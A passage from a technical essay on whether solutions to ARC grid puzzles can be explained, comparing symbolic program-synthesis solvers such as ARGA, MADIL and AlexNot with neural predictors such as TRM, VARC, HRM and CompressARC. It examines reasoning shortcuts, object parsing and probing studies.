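for every object whose size is not 6: set its colour to blue
for every object whose size is 6:     set its colour to red
```

The part that selects objects is called a filter, and the part that changes them is called a transformation. ARGA has four basic filters, which test an object's colour, its size, and the colour and size of its neighbours. It has eleven transformations, which include recolouring, moving, rotating and extending an object. Filters can be combined using "and", "or", "not", "some" and "every", so they can become fairly elaborate. For example, this one selects objects whose neighbours are all blue:

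$$\text{Node}(n) \land \forall y \, \big(\text{neighbor}(n, y) \Rightarrow \text{color}(y, \text{blue})\big)$$

Someone who has studied logic can read this without difficulty. Others would need the English version, and someone would have to write it.

A step can also take its settings from the grid. In another puzzle, each grey object should take the colour of a one-cell object next to it, so the program looks up the neighbour's colour instead of using a fixed colour. For the red-object puzzle, ARGA would need a filter for the smallest object, since no fixed size works in all three demonstrations.

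ARGA can also divide a grid into objects in several ways, and each program specifies which one it uses. The choice matters in a puzzle where red columns move up until they hit a blue object. Two red columns that touch move by different amounts in the demonstrations, so the right program has to treat each column as a separate object, even though they look like one. A reader who sees which division the program uses can tell which shapes it will move together.

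The search also uses what stays the same. If none of the selected objects moves in the demonstrations, ARGA adds the constraint "position unchanged" and skips any step that would move or reshape them. Such constraints explain why the solver rejected a whole family of programs, but not why it chose this one over others that satisfy the same constraints.

Xu and colleagues tested ARGA on 160 puzzles that involve recolouring, moving or extending objects. It solved 57, while the program that won the 2020 contest solved 64. ARGA searched far more selectively, considering about 7,500 intermediate states on average for the puzzles it solved, compared with about 2.2 million for the winner. It was slower (179 seconds against 77), but Xu and colleagues wrote it in Python, while the winner was written in C++, which is much faster.

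How often a program that fits the demonstrations fails the test is more interesting for interpretability. ARGA fitted all the demonstrations in 63 puzzles and got the test right in 57, while the winner fitted 79 and got 64 right. Xu and colleagues conclude that the winner overfits more often, finding programs that match the demonstrations by accident. If so, a language built around objects may make a program that fits the demonstrations more likely to be the one a person would have written. The comparison somewhat favours ARGA, though, because Xu and colleagues chose puzzles about objects and developed ARGA's language using some of the same 160 puzzles.

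They describe the resulting programs as "correct and easy to understand". The grey-object program certainly is, but they did not ask any readers about the others. More recently, Joffe and Eliasmith (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, also express solutions as programs about objects, in a language made for the purpose.

### Preferring the shorter description

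Ferré (2025), in *MADIL*, uses a selection rule that gives a definite reason for choosing one fitting program over another. MADIL is a symbolic solver based on the minimum description length principle, according to which the best model of some data is the one that compresses it most. If $M$ is a candidate program and $E$ is the set of demonstrations, the solver looks for the program with the lowest total

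$$L(M, E) = L(M) + L(E \mid M)$$

Here $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the program, so it is large when the program is complicated. The other term, $L(E \mid M)$, is the number of bits needed to write down the demonstrations once the program is known, so it is large when the program leaves much of the grids unexplained.

In the red-object puzzle, for example, each cell has ten possible colours and so takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, which means the contents of a 10-by-10 grid take about 332 bits. Ferré's code for whole numbers adds about 15 bits for the height and width. The three output grids therefore take around 1,040 bits if the solver has no rule. If a program can compute them from the inputs, they take no bits, because anyone with the program and the inputs can work them out.

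A program that merely stores the three output grids moves the 1,040 bits from the second term to the first and saves nothing. MADIL's correct programs for one set of puzzles averaged 15 symbols, chosen from about 70 kinds, which takes very roughly 90 bits. Description length therefore gives a clear reason to prefer a real rule to a memorised list, but it still can't separate "smallest" from "leftmost" if the two are equally long.

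In practice, Ferré multiplies the second term by 100 because the demonstrations are only a small sample of the grid pairs the rule should cover. The plain formula gives them too little weight and can stop the search before it has found an important part of the rule. With the weight, the solver will accept up to 100 bits of extra program to save one bit in describing the demonstrations. Without it, MADIL lost 6 of the 71 puzzles that at least one version of it had solved, although a weight of 10 worked just as well as 100. The choice of program therefore depends partly on a number that Ferré picked because it worked.

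MADIL's programs look different from ARGA's. Each has two halves, one that takes the input grid apart and another that puts the output together from the pieces. Ferré prints a complete program for a puzzle in which two lines divide the input into quarters and only the top left quarter contains a shape. In simplified notation, it amounts to

```
input:   background of colour b
         lines of colour s dividing the grid into quarters
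         top left quarter: a shape m in a single colour
         other quarters: empty
output:  background of colour b
         shape m in colour s, mirrored across and down
```

A reader can see from this where each part of the output comes from. The shape comes from the top left quarter and its new colour from the dividing lines, while its original colour isn't used. The program also shows which details can vary. Every demonstration has a black background, but the program refers to the background only as `b`, so it would work equally well with another colour. The program doesn't specify black because MADIL removes details from the input half of a finished program when the program predicts just as well without them.

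MADIL scored 15.1% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on the private contest puzzles. For 69 of the public puzzles, it found a program that fitted every demonstration, and 57 of those programs also got the test right. These 57 programs ranged from 3 to 46 symbols. Ferré describes MADIL's predictions as interpretable, again without testing this on readers, and the claim is surely more convincing for a program of 3 symbols than for one of 46.

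Case and Danger's solver, AlexNot, also relies on compression and contains no neural networks. It uses an evolutionary search to look for the programs that best compress the demonstrations, counting both a program's errors and its complexity. To avoid varying programs blindly, the search uses a set of pattern-matchers, pieces of ordinary code that look for regularities based on core knowledge. Case and Danger compare the pattern-matchers to intuition because they suggest what to try next.

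This makes it a purer case than a solver in which a language model proposes the programs. The program, the search and the pattern-matchers are all code, so a patient reader could in principle follow the whole process, including how the solver found its rule. Case and Danger call this kind of reasoning "100% interpretable and verifiable".

AlexNot also returns a set of candidate programs with an estimate of how probable each one is, which Case and Danger call an approximate Bayesian distribution. For the red-object puzzle, a reader might see the smallest-object program and the leftmost-object program with similar probabilities, if the search found both. That would be more informative than either program alone, because the reader could see that the demonstrations don't establish which rule is correct.

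AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and 31.53% on the contest leaderboard when paired with a neural solver. It needed 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. At the cost that Case and Danger report, one dollar would pay for more than 28,000 puzzles. They describe the 13.33% score as on par with the top three entries in the 2025 contest. It is close to the third-place score, which ARC Prize lists as 12.64%, but well below the winner's 24.03%, and the contest used a different set of puzzles. In 2026, the agent system that Frieder describes reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

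Case and Danger measured AlexNot's scores, how well it estimates its own uncertainty, and the effect of changing or removing parts of it. They also adapted it to recover known equations in physics, biology and business from small amounts of noisy data. Equations show readable output well because scientists already use them to explain things to one another, but recovering them doesn't show that people can follow AlexNot's programs for grid puzzles.

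### Learning from programs that fail

The best practical evidence for the argument may be how developers use their own solvers' mistakes. Ferré examined MADIL's failures on the 400 training puzzles, which developers are free to study. In 21 of them, MADIL had found a program that fitted the demonstrations but gave a wrong answer on the test. The main cause was that the program divided the grid wrongly and compensated with an odd calculation that happened to give the right result on the demonstrations. Ferré could see this from the calculations, which he called "really contrived and artificial".

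If a calculation looks contrived, it ought to take many bits to describe, and the solver should have rejected it. So either MADIL's formula assigns too few bits to complicated calculations, or the weight of 100 on the demonstrations is too high.

Ferré also examined 62 training puzzles that MADIL seemed able to solve but had found no program for. In 21 of these, the solution required a step that made the description longer before a later step made it shorter, and MADIL's search did not accept such steps. In another 15, the few descriptions of each grid that MADIL kept were too similar, so it never considered the step it needed. These causes lie in different parts of the solver, and Ferré suggests a repair for each, such as letting the search occasionally accept a longer description.

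These conclusions would have been much harder to reach from a list of wrong output grids alone. But Ferré designed MADIL and knows its language better than anyone. The suggested repairs are also plans for future work, so it is not yet clear how many of the puzzles they would fix.

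## The case that readable code leaves much unexplained

A program shows how a solver turned the test input into its answer, but before that program runs, the solver has already divided the grid into objects, labeled them, and picked one program out of the many it could have returned. The program may also be too long or too strange for most people to follow. Each of these four points is a separate objection to the idea that a symbolic solution is self-explanatory, and some are much easier to answer than others.

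### What counts as an object

Take a 4-by-4 grid with five blue cells (B) and the rule "paint the largest object red" (R).

```
input        corners join     corners don't join
B B . .      R R . .          R R . .
. B . .      . R . .          . R . .
. . B B      . . R R          . . B B
. . . .      . . . .          . . . .
```

The three blue cells at the top left touch the other two only at a corner, so the parser's setting for corner contact determines whether the grid contains one object or two.

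*Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) describes a solver that chooses among six definitions of an object. On this small grid, the six definitions lead to three different answers and two ties.

| What counts as one object | Objects found | Cells that turn red |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of one colour that touch at an edge or corner | 1 | all five |
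| Cells of one colour that touch at an edge | 2 | the three at the top left |
| A vertical run of one colour | 4 | the two in the second column |
| A horizontal run of one colour | 3 | one of two pairs (a tie) |
| All cells of one colour | 1 | all five |
| Each coloured cell by itself | 5 | one of the five (a tie) |

Researchers treat corner contact differently. *Compositional-ARC* (2025), a dataset of puzzles about moving and rotating shapes, defines cells that touch at a corner as connected. *Unraveling the ARC Puzzle* (2023) treats connection as a matter of degree. Two cells that touch at a corner get a distance of 2 if they have the same colour and 5 if they don't, and a greater distance makes them less likely to belong to the same object. *Generalized Planning for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Lei, Lipovetzky and Ehinger, 2024) shows a puzzle for which only the shared-edge definition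 is reasonable, so its solver tries several definitions.

The division into objects also affects how simple the program looks. Favole and colleagues point out that a program can move a shape in one step if the parser treats it as a single object, but needs several steps if the parser splits it. A program may therefore be short because the parser has already done the difficult part. Their parser has many settings besides corner contact, such as which colour is the background, whether long lines divide the grid into zones, and whether an enclosed gap counts as a separate object.

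Printing the parser's settings along with the program would answer most of this objection. The parser is usually ordinary code that gives the same result every time, so a reader who has the settings can list the objects and see exactly what the program worked on. The reader still won't know why the solver chose one way of dividing the grid into objects over another, but the same is true of every other choice in the program.

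The reply is weaker if a neural network does some of the dividing. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds connected cells with ordinary code but may use a language model to name shapes or to pick the background colour in ambiguous grids. A reader can see the name the model gave a shape but can't trace how the model chose it.

### Labels with the wrong meaning

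Researchers have studied this problem in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. In a typical system, a network detects concepts in an image, and fixed rules turn those concepts into a decision. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so developers often train the network only on whether the final decision was right. This training does not ensure that the concept named `pedestrian` responds to pedestrians.

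*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses "reasoning shortcuts", in which a system gets the right answers using concepts with the wrong meanings. One of its examples is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network swaps the two concepts, the car still stops when it should.

| On the road | Network reports | Decision | Right decision? |
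|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | yes |
| pedestrian | red light | stop | yes |
| red light | pedestrian | stop | yes |
| both | both | stop | yes |

When a pedestrian steps out, the car correctly stops, but its explanation is that it stopped for a red light, and there is no red light. More training data of the same kind would not expose this mistake, because the car already makes the right decision in all four possible cases. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would treat a pedestrian as a red light and keep driving.

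Marconato and Vergari's team also show how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let $g$ be the true concepts in a training example, $\alpha$ a way of translating true concepts into reported ones, and $\beta$ the fixed rule. The number of translations that always give the right answer is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every training example } g\big]$$

Only one of these translations is intended, and the rest are shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network reads two handwritten digits, one at a time, and a rule adds them. The training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network can read the 4 and the 5 as any two digits that add up to 9 (10 ways), and the 3 and the 2 as any two that add up to 5 (6 ways). That makes 60 translations, of which 59 are wrong. Adding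 the example 2 + 2 = 4 would leave 10, and also adding 4 + 4 = 8 would leave only the right one. More data can solve the problem here, but not for the car, because its rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike.

Nobody knows how common shortcuts are in real applications, but researchers have found them in many of the field's standard tests. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares a neurosymbolic system called Scallop, whose network learns from the final answers, with a general-purpose model not trained for the task. In the overwhelming majority of problems that only Scallop got right, its network produced wrong symbols that happened to lead to the right answer. In one case, the network misjudged an object's size, but the program ignored that object.

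Defenders of symbolic ARC solvers can fairly reply that most of these solvers contain no such network. A grid is already a table of numbers. Blue is always the same number, and `size` counts cells, so the code determines what each label means. A programmer can still give a function a misleading name, but a reader can detect that by reading its code.

The objection does apply to solvers that learn their labels. Suppose a solver gets a property called `is_smallest` from a network trained on puzzles where the smallest object was usually on the left. For the red-object puzzle, the solver might return "recolour the object for which `is_smallest` is true". This looks like the intended rule, but the program might be recolouring the leftmost object. A reader would then misunderstand the code even though it did produce the answer.

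The risk is greater if the system learns its rules as well as its concepts, as an ARC solver with learned labels would. Marconato and colleagues explain that the concepts and the rule can then both be wrong in ways that cancel out, and that these joint shortcuts can far outnumber ordinary ones. Giving the system correct labels for its concepts helps but doesn't guarantee that it will learn the correct rule.

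One remedy is to tie each concept to at least one labelled example. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that this provably reduces shortcuts if the concepts are distinct enough, although developers have had to design a new training objective for each task. Another is to train five to ten networks that all give the right answers but differ in their concepts wherever possible. In the driving example, the networks' labels would match for green lights but differ for pedestrians, so a user would at least know which labels to distrust.

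### Why the solver returned this program

The program also leaves out how the solver found it. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver is an interesting case because its programs are readable, but it finds them by comparing long lists of numbers. It describes each object by its colour, centre and shape, and encodes each of these as a vector of 4,096 numbers, so that similar objects get similar vectors. (A fixed formula does the encoding, so the solver doesn't have to learn it from data.)

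The solver first ranks the six definitions of an object, preferring those that produce few objects and make it clear which input object became which output object. It then matches each output object to the most similar input object and considers only operations that affect the property in which the two differ most. If they differ mainly in colour, for example, it tries recolouring. Finally, it looks for the smallest set of operations that accounts for all the demonstrations.

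The result is a list of rules such as "if the colour is not grey and the shape is one pixel, generate an orange 3-by-3 square". But the "if" part is often a small neural network. It learns a typical example of the objects the rule applies to, compares each new object with it, and applies the rule if the resulting probability is above 50%.

This can make a rule harder to paraphrase than it looks. In one puzzle, the shortest stripe turns red and the tallest turns blue. The solver considers each object separately, so it can't compare the stripes. Its network has learned to respond to short and tall stripes, which isn't quite the same as the shortest and the tallest. The difference could matter on a grid where every stripe was tall. In a set of simpler puzzles, Joffe and Eliasmith found that the solver sometimes moved U-shaped objects when it should have moved only O-shaped ones, because the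 demonstrations contained nothing similar to an O that stayed in place.

The same limitation would affect the red-object puzzle, where being on the left separates the red objects from the blue ones but no fixed size does. If the solver returned a rule about position, it would do so because its language can't easily express "smallest", and the rule wouldn't show that.

Joffe and Eliasmith call the whole process interpretable because the solver considers few candidates and a person can trace every step. This is reasonable for the search, since a person could recompute the similarity score that determines each choice. But they concede that the networks for choosing an operation's settings, such as the new colour, are less interpretable than those for deciding whether a rule applies.

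If a language model proposes the rules, nobody can trace the search this way. Das and colleagues' system gives a language model a list of the objects in each grid and asks which of 22 basic patterns could explain the change. It keeps the patterns that recur across the demonstrations. In their equations, Das and colleagues describe these patterns as programs that a computer executes exactly, but they explain that the working system often doesn't run them. If the patterns aren't simple enough to run, the system turns them into a hint, and a language model reads the hint and produces the output grid.

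The hints raised the full system's score on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 from 17.5% to 24.4%. But the model may apply a hint wrongly or not use it at all. The full system also has the model produce several grids and takes a majority vote on each cell, so its final answer may match none of them. Suppose three candidate grids for the red-object puzzle each paint a different object red. Each object then gets two votes for blue and one for red, so the final grid leaves all three objects blue, which none of the model's candidate rules would have done.

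### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

Greenblatt's system in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) does run its programs. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle, picked the 12 that came closest to reproducing the demonstrations, and had the model write about 3,000 corrected versions of these. The system then ran the programs on the test input and took a majority vote among those that fitted every demonstration. It solved 50% of a sample of 100 public test puzzles, with three guesses at each. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, a post about a successor, reports that a version with fewer programs scored 43% on the public leaderboard.

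Several programs may have produced the grid that wins the vote. For the red-object puzzle, some of these programs might select the smallest object and others the leftmost. Each program is a readable account of one way to get the submitted answer, but the system has no single rule to report.

People disagreed about whether this system was symbolic. In the comments on Greenblatt's post, a reader quoted Chollet as saying that a language model combined with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic, because an interpreter is "a symbolic system of enormous complexity". Chollet considered it a form of program synthesis to generate many programs and run each one, with the neural network suggesting where to search. Greenblatt replied that if any use of Python counts as neurosymbolic, the claim that neurosymbolic methods are necessary is not very interesting. The same could then be said of human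 software engineers, who are also much worse at their jobs without an interpreter. The reader answered that the claim could still be wrong, since a language model might score highly by returning the grids directly.

Both sides were mainly arguing about what language models can do, and the label matters less for interpretability. In Chollet's description, the interpreter is the readable part and the choice of programs is the unreadable part, and Greenblatt doesn't seem to dispute that. Another commenter suggested training a language model on such programs until it could write the code and then the answer grid without running the code. Its output might look just like that of Greenblatt's system, but the code would not have produced the grid.

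Systems also differ in how much of the choice is neural. Favole and colleagues describe Dyachenko's system, in which a language model writes the first batch of programs and a genetic algorithm then varies and selects them without using the model again. On 60 puzzles, the model's own programs solved 2 and the genetic search solved another 4. At the other extreme, one of Berman's systems evolves instructions not in Python but in English, which anyone can read but no interpreter can run. Case and Danger's solver contains no neural network, so a symbolic solver doesn't have to be opaque in this way.

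### Long programs and unfamiliar operations

Even a program with a fully traceable history may be hard to read. Lei and colleagues give an example in which every one-cell object turns black. A child could follow that sentence. Their solver's program takes about eight lines, and it amounts to this:

```
for each colour c:
    for each object n:
        if n has one cell and its colour is c:
            change its colour from c to black
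```

The actual program is harder to follow than this version because it has no "for" or "if". It keeps two pointers, one to an object and one to a colour, and jumps between numbered lines depending on whether a pointer could move forward. With three objects and four colours, a person tracing it by hand would work through 12 recolouring attempts. A reader might also wonder why it loops over colours, since the rule doesn't depend on the object's original colour. The language's recolouring operation requires the old colour as well as the new one, so the program has to try every colour.

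Designers of these languages can shorten programs by adding more powerful operations. For example, Lei and colleagues include one that swaps the colours of two objects, although a longer program could do the same with the basic recolouring operation. They added it to make the search easier, but it also helps the reader.

However, a reader then has more operations to learn. Languages that can express solutions to all existing ARC puzzles are "massive", according to Joffe and Eliasmith. Learning the operations is worthwhile for someone who studies hundreds of solutions, such as a solver's developer, but someone who wants to understand a single answer might prefer a longer program made of familiar steps.

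A developer can also rewrite a clumsy program more clearly and run both versions on many grids to see whether they agree. This works well for the example above, where one line of a richer language could replace the program. It takes more effort if the program is full of special cases, because the developer has to understand them to rewrite it.

### When running the program is enough

The best general reply to these objections is that a person who can run and check a program may not need to know how the solver found it, just as people use software every day without knowing how its programmers came up with it. Whether this is a good answer depends on what the person wants the program for.

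The program is a good explanation for someone who wants to trace how the solver produced a particular grid, or find where it made a mistake. It also suits someone who wants to prove something about the program, since the proof is equally valid whether a person, an evolutionary search or GPT-4o wrote the code. But the system must have actually executed the program, which rules out the hints in Das and colleagues' system, and its labels must have reliable meanings. Marconato and colleagues note that reasoning shortcuts do no harm if the user only wants accurate answers that obey the rules, but cause trouble when someone reads the explanation or reuses the concepts elsewhere.

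Usually, the only way to judge whether a program will work on a new grid is to check whether it reproduces the demonstrations. How well this check predicts a correct answer depends on the solver. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, 57 of the 69 MADIL programs that reproduced the demonstrations also solved the test. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver reproduced all the demonstrations for 134 of the same puzzles (33.5%) but solved the test for only 12 (3%).

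Part of the reason may be that Joffe and Eliasmith's language includes an operation that can create any object from any other, which makes it easy to reproduce a demonstration without finding the rule. A user needs to know which solver wrote the program and how often that solver's programs have been right, and the code includes neither fact. The user doesn't need to know about this operation or understand the vectors.

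Running the program also does little to help someone improve the solver or judge how well it handles unfamiliar puzzles. A commenter on Greenblatt's post claimed that GPT-4o's training data had included the public puzzles, and asked how much this had affected the score. Greenblatt thought this was very unlikely to explain much of the performance, but agreed that it was worth checking. The programs can't settle the question, because a correct program could look the same whether GPT-4o had worked out the rule or remembered it.

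## The case that neural predictors can be explained too

A direct grid predictor gives no rule with its answer, so anyone who wants an explanation has to find one afterwards. Some researchers look inside the network for signs of a rule. Others look only at its outputs and search for a program that reproduces them.

### From grid to grid

A neural network works on numbers, so it must first convert the grid into them. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) turns each cell into a token. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2025) treats a puzzle as a sequence, in a compact encoding with 125 tokens. VARC, the predictor from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), cuts the grid into patches, as many image-recognition networks do with photographs.

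Like Vakde's predictor, TRM and VARC learn a vector for each puzzle, and neither network receives the demonstrations when it answers. In training, the network gets one demonstration input and the puzzle's vector, and learns to produce the matching output. For the red-object puzzle, this happens many times with each of the three demonstrations. To answer, the network then gets the test input and the same vector.

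Developers schedule this training differently. VARC trains first on ARC's training puzzles and hundreds of thousands of generated examples, then separately on each test puzzle's demonstrations. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) describes an extension called Embed-TTT, which can adjust only the puzzle's vector at this last stage and still solves a significant fraction of the puzzles. TRM trains on the demonstrations of all the test puzzles at once.

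To produce an answer, TRM repeats two updates, which *Resample the Answer* (2026) writes as

$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \;\; \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z) \;\; \text{(once)}$$

Here $x$ is the encoded input, $y$ is the provisional answer, $z$ is a working state, and $f$ is a two-layer network. TRM runs this cycle three times in each of up to 16 rounds, so $f$ can run up to 336 times. A final layer then converts $y$ into a colour for each cell. Nothing converts $z$ into a grid. For a 30-by-30 grid, $y$ and $z$ each contain about 470,000 numbers.

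No rule appears because training only compares the output's cells with the correct cells, so any numbers that produce the right colours will do. Nobody decides what the 200th number in $z$ stands for, and it may not stand for anything a person could name.

The submitted grid also usually comes from many runs. TRM's standard procedure makes 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, for example by swapping colours or rotating the grids, predicts an answer for each and takes a majority vote. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that TRM solved 40% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles this way, compared with 29.25% in a single run. Even a perfect explanation of one run would therefore cover only one of the votes that decide the submitted grid.

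### What a puzzle's vector contains

Roye-Azar and colleagues also gave TRM the wrong vector for each puzzle without changing the grids or weights, and its score fell from 40% to zero. Removing the puzzle vectors from Vakde's predictor lowered its score only from 44% to 24%. Vakde probably trained that version without vectors from the start, in which case it could have learned to recognise some puzzles from their grids.

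Roye-Azar and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that the vector retrieves a kind of program, which the rest of the network then interprets. If that were right, someone who could decode the vector could read the rule. Vakde instead thinks TRM is "more like a lookup table", because its puzzle vectors contain over 100 million numbers in total, compared with 7 million in the rest of the network.

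In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) examined such vectors in detail. They wrote a generator that builds each puzzle from a layout (what is in the grid), a selector (which objects to change) and an action (how to change them). In these terms, the red-object puzzle has a layout of three blue objects, the selector "smallest" and the action "recolour red". They generated 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count", with three demonstrations and ten test inputs per puzzle. They reviewed every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent annotator then identified the intended concept 96.75% of the time.

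They tested eight language models that reason in words, and trained VARC and TRM from scratch on the demonstrations.

| Model | Test inputs solved | Puzzles with all ten solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (best language model) | 63.48% | 23.17% |
| VARC | 17.59% | 2% |
| TRM | 7.43% | 0.1% |
| VARC, trained on 24 demonstrations per puzzle | 77.4% | 58.3% |

VARC and TRM ran without test-time training, altered copies of the puzzles or voting, so these scores understate what they can do. The last row suggests that VARC's main problem was having only three demonstrations, from which it may have learned partial rules or shortcuts.

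To see how a network organises puzzles, Mondorf and colleagues measured distances between its puzzle vectors. Take a puzzle $i$, a puzzle $j$ with the same action and a puzzle $k$ with a different one. If $h_i$, $h_j$ and $h_k$ are their vectors and $d$ is the distance between two vectors, the score is

$$P\big(d(h_i, h_j) < d(h_i, h_k)\big)$$

or how often the puzzle with the same action is the closer of the two. Chance gives 50%. They repeated this for layouts, selectors and concepts. A language model has no learned puzzle vectors, so they used its internal activity at the end of the third demonstration, averaged over eight sets of demonstrations for the same puzzle.

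| Puzzles have the same | VARC | Qwen3.5-27B (layer 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 86.2% | 73.4% |
| Concept | 70.8% | 64.5% |
| Layout | 57.1% | 62.5% |
| Selector | 54.8% | 57.7% |

Puzzles that recolour objects therefore tend to be near each other, even if they belong to different concepts. The same is true of puzzles that remove objects and puzzles that move them. On a two-dimensional map of VARC's vectors, puzzles that paint objects in a checkerboard pattern form their own cluster, with pink and grey checkerboards in separate parts of it.

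Puzzles with the same action might look alike, so Mondorf and colleagues repeated the measurement using only pairs $j$ and $k$ with the same type of layout and similar visual features, such as grid size, colours and the number of cells that change. Under the strictest matching, the score for actions fell only to 71.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and was 86.4% for VARC. Visual features alone gave about 60%. The clusters therefore reflect more than appearance, or at least more than the features the team measured.

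But a cluster does not show that the network uses the information. Training might give recolouring puzzles similar vectors even if the network relies on something else in those vectors when it draws the answer. Mondorf and colleagues concede that the link between the clusters and the networks' behaviour is only a correlation, and suggest moving a vector towards a different cluster to see how the output changes. For example, one could give VARC the red-object test input but shift the puzzle's vector towards those of puzzles that delete objects. If an object disappeared from the output, that would be good evidence that the network uses the information. The experiment with the wrong vectors was a crude version of this test, but Roye-Azar's team reported only the score, not what TRM drew instead.

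The clusters also leave out much of the rule. VARC failed on more than 80% of the test inputs even though its vectors cluster strongly by action, so capturing the right kind of action is far from enough to solve a puzzle. For the red-object puzzle, the open question is whether the selector the network uses is size or position, and vectors cluster most weakly by selector, barely above chance. (The vectors might still contain the selector in a form that has little effect on distance.) Finding the red-object puzzle among the recolouring puzzles would tell a researcher little that isn't obvious from the output grid.

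### Changing the network to see what matters

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) tests whether the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) uses the information that researchers can find in it. HRM is TRM's larger predecessor, and has a high-level state that changes slowly and a low-level state that changes more often. On ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, probes trained on the high-level state predicted with 97.2% accuracy whether a cell changes colour, and with 82% accuracy whether it lies on an object's boundary.

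The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because most cells in a typical puzzle don't change. If the grid in the first demonstration of the red-object puzzle is 10 by 10, a probe that always predicted "no change" would get 98 of the 100 cells right.

Rodrigues and Kang then erased the part of HRM's activity that a probe had relied on. In Sudoku and maze puzzles, this did about as much damage as erasing a random part of the same size, so the network didn't depend on the information in the form the probe could read. They left ARC out of this experiment because its puzzles vary so much that the effects would be hard to interpret.

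Rodrigues and Kang did try a related method, a sparse autoencoder, on ARC. This is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Deleting the 50 most active features raised HRM's accuracy on ARC cells by 1.27 percentage points, and deleting 50 random ones raised it by 1.28, so they had not found the features behind HRM's answers. They conclude that HRM's computation is spread across its whole state, although they accept that activity may be the wrong basis for choosing features.

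Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, disturbed a network's activity at a single cell and measured how much of the resulting change stayed within the same object, defined as a group of cells of one colour that share edges. In the high-level state, the figure was 62% for HRM, compared with 38% expected by chance. For TRM it was 75%, compared with 31%. Neither network was given a list of objects, so this is some evidence that they learned to treat objects as units.

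However, this result comes from only 30 examples per network. The chance figures account for the sizes of the objects but not for the fact that an object's cells are next to each other, so a disturbance that spread to any nearby cells would also beat chance. The measurement also shows how far information travels, but not what that information is. To find the smallest object, a network has to compare objects, and a disturbance that stays inside one object gives no information about that comparison.

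Averages can also hide how a network arrives at a particular answer. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed HRM through difficult Sudoku puzzles. Averaged over many puzzles, its error fell smoothly each round, as if it were improving its answer a little at a time. On individual puzzles, the error often stayed level for many rounds and then suddenly dropped to zero. On others, HRM settled on a wrong answer and stayed there. It could even fail on a Sudoku with one empty cell. Ren and Liu conclude that it guesses. Rodrigues and Kang describe the same network as gradually refining a solution, but most of their evidence for this is averages.

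HRM may behave differently on ARC than on Sudoku. Still, the Sudoku result is a reason for caution about figures like those for TRM, which scored 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.50% after its fourth. Roye-Azar's team reasonably infer that the later steps add little to the score, but an average over 400 puzzles doesn't show what the steps contributed to any one of them.

### A network with readable parts

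*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) introduces CompressARC, the most encouraging case for explaining a neural predictor from the inside. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on each puzzle, without seeing any others. After 2,000 training steps, which take about 20 minutes per puzzle, it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles.

Like MADIL, it uses the minimum description length principle. Its network turns a code into a full set of grids, including the missing one. Training reduces the combined amount of information in the code and in the corrections needed to reproduce the known grids. The code consists of 18 tables whose axes have fixed meanings, such as colour and direction, or example and row. Because training reduces the information in the code, it tends to empty any table that the puzzle doesn't need.

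Liao and Gu examined the code for a puzzle in which light blue lines divide the grid into boxes. The corner boxes stay black, the middle one turns magenta, and the top, bottom, left and right boxes turn red, blue, yellow and green. After training, 14 of the 18 tables were empty. Two of the others recorded which rows and columns contained the light blue lines, and another matched colours with directions. A person taking notes on the puzzle might well write down the same things.

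The colour table is easy to misread, though. It matches up with blue and down with red, but the top box is red and the bottom box is blue. Left and right are also swapped. The network uses each direction's colour for the box on the opposite side, so someone who followed the table literally would get all four boxes wrong. To interpret the table correctly, a reader has to know how the network's weights use it, and the weights have no labels.

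There is also some evidence that the network depends on the tables. In some repeat runs, one of the four remaining tables emptied as well, and CompressARC then typically failed to find the answer. This is better evidence than a cluster because the failures coincided with the loss of information, though nobody removed the table deliberately. Liao and Gu call the run they analysed lucky because the colour table almost emptied before recovering.

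The tables are readable largely because Liao and Gu chose the axes by hand to suit ARC. In that respect CompressARC resembles a symbolic solver. They also designed the network's operations by hand, which helps explain some of its failures. For example, it can generally extend a pattern a short distance but not a long one, and in one puzzle it continued a pattern correctly from the edge before guessing near the centre.

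### Fitting a program to a wrong answer

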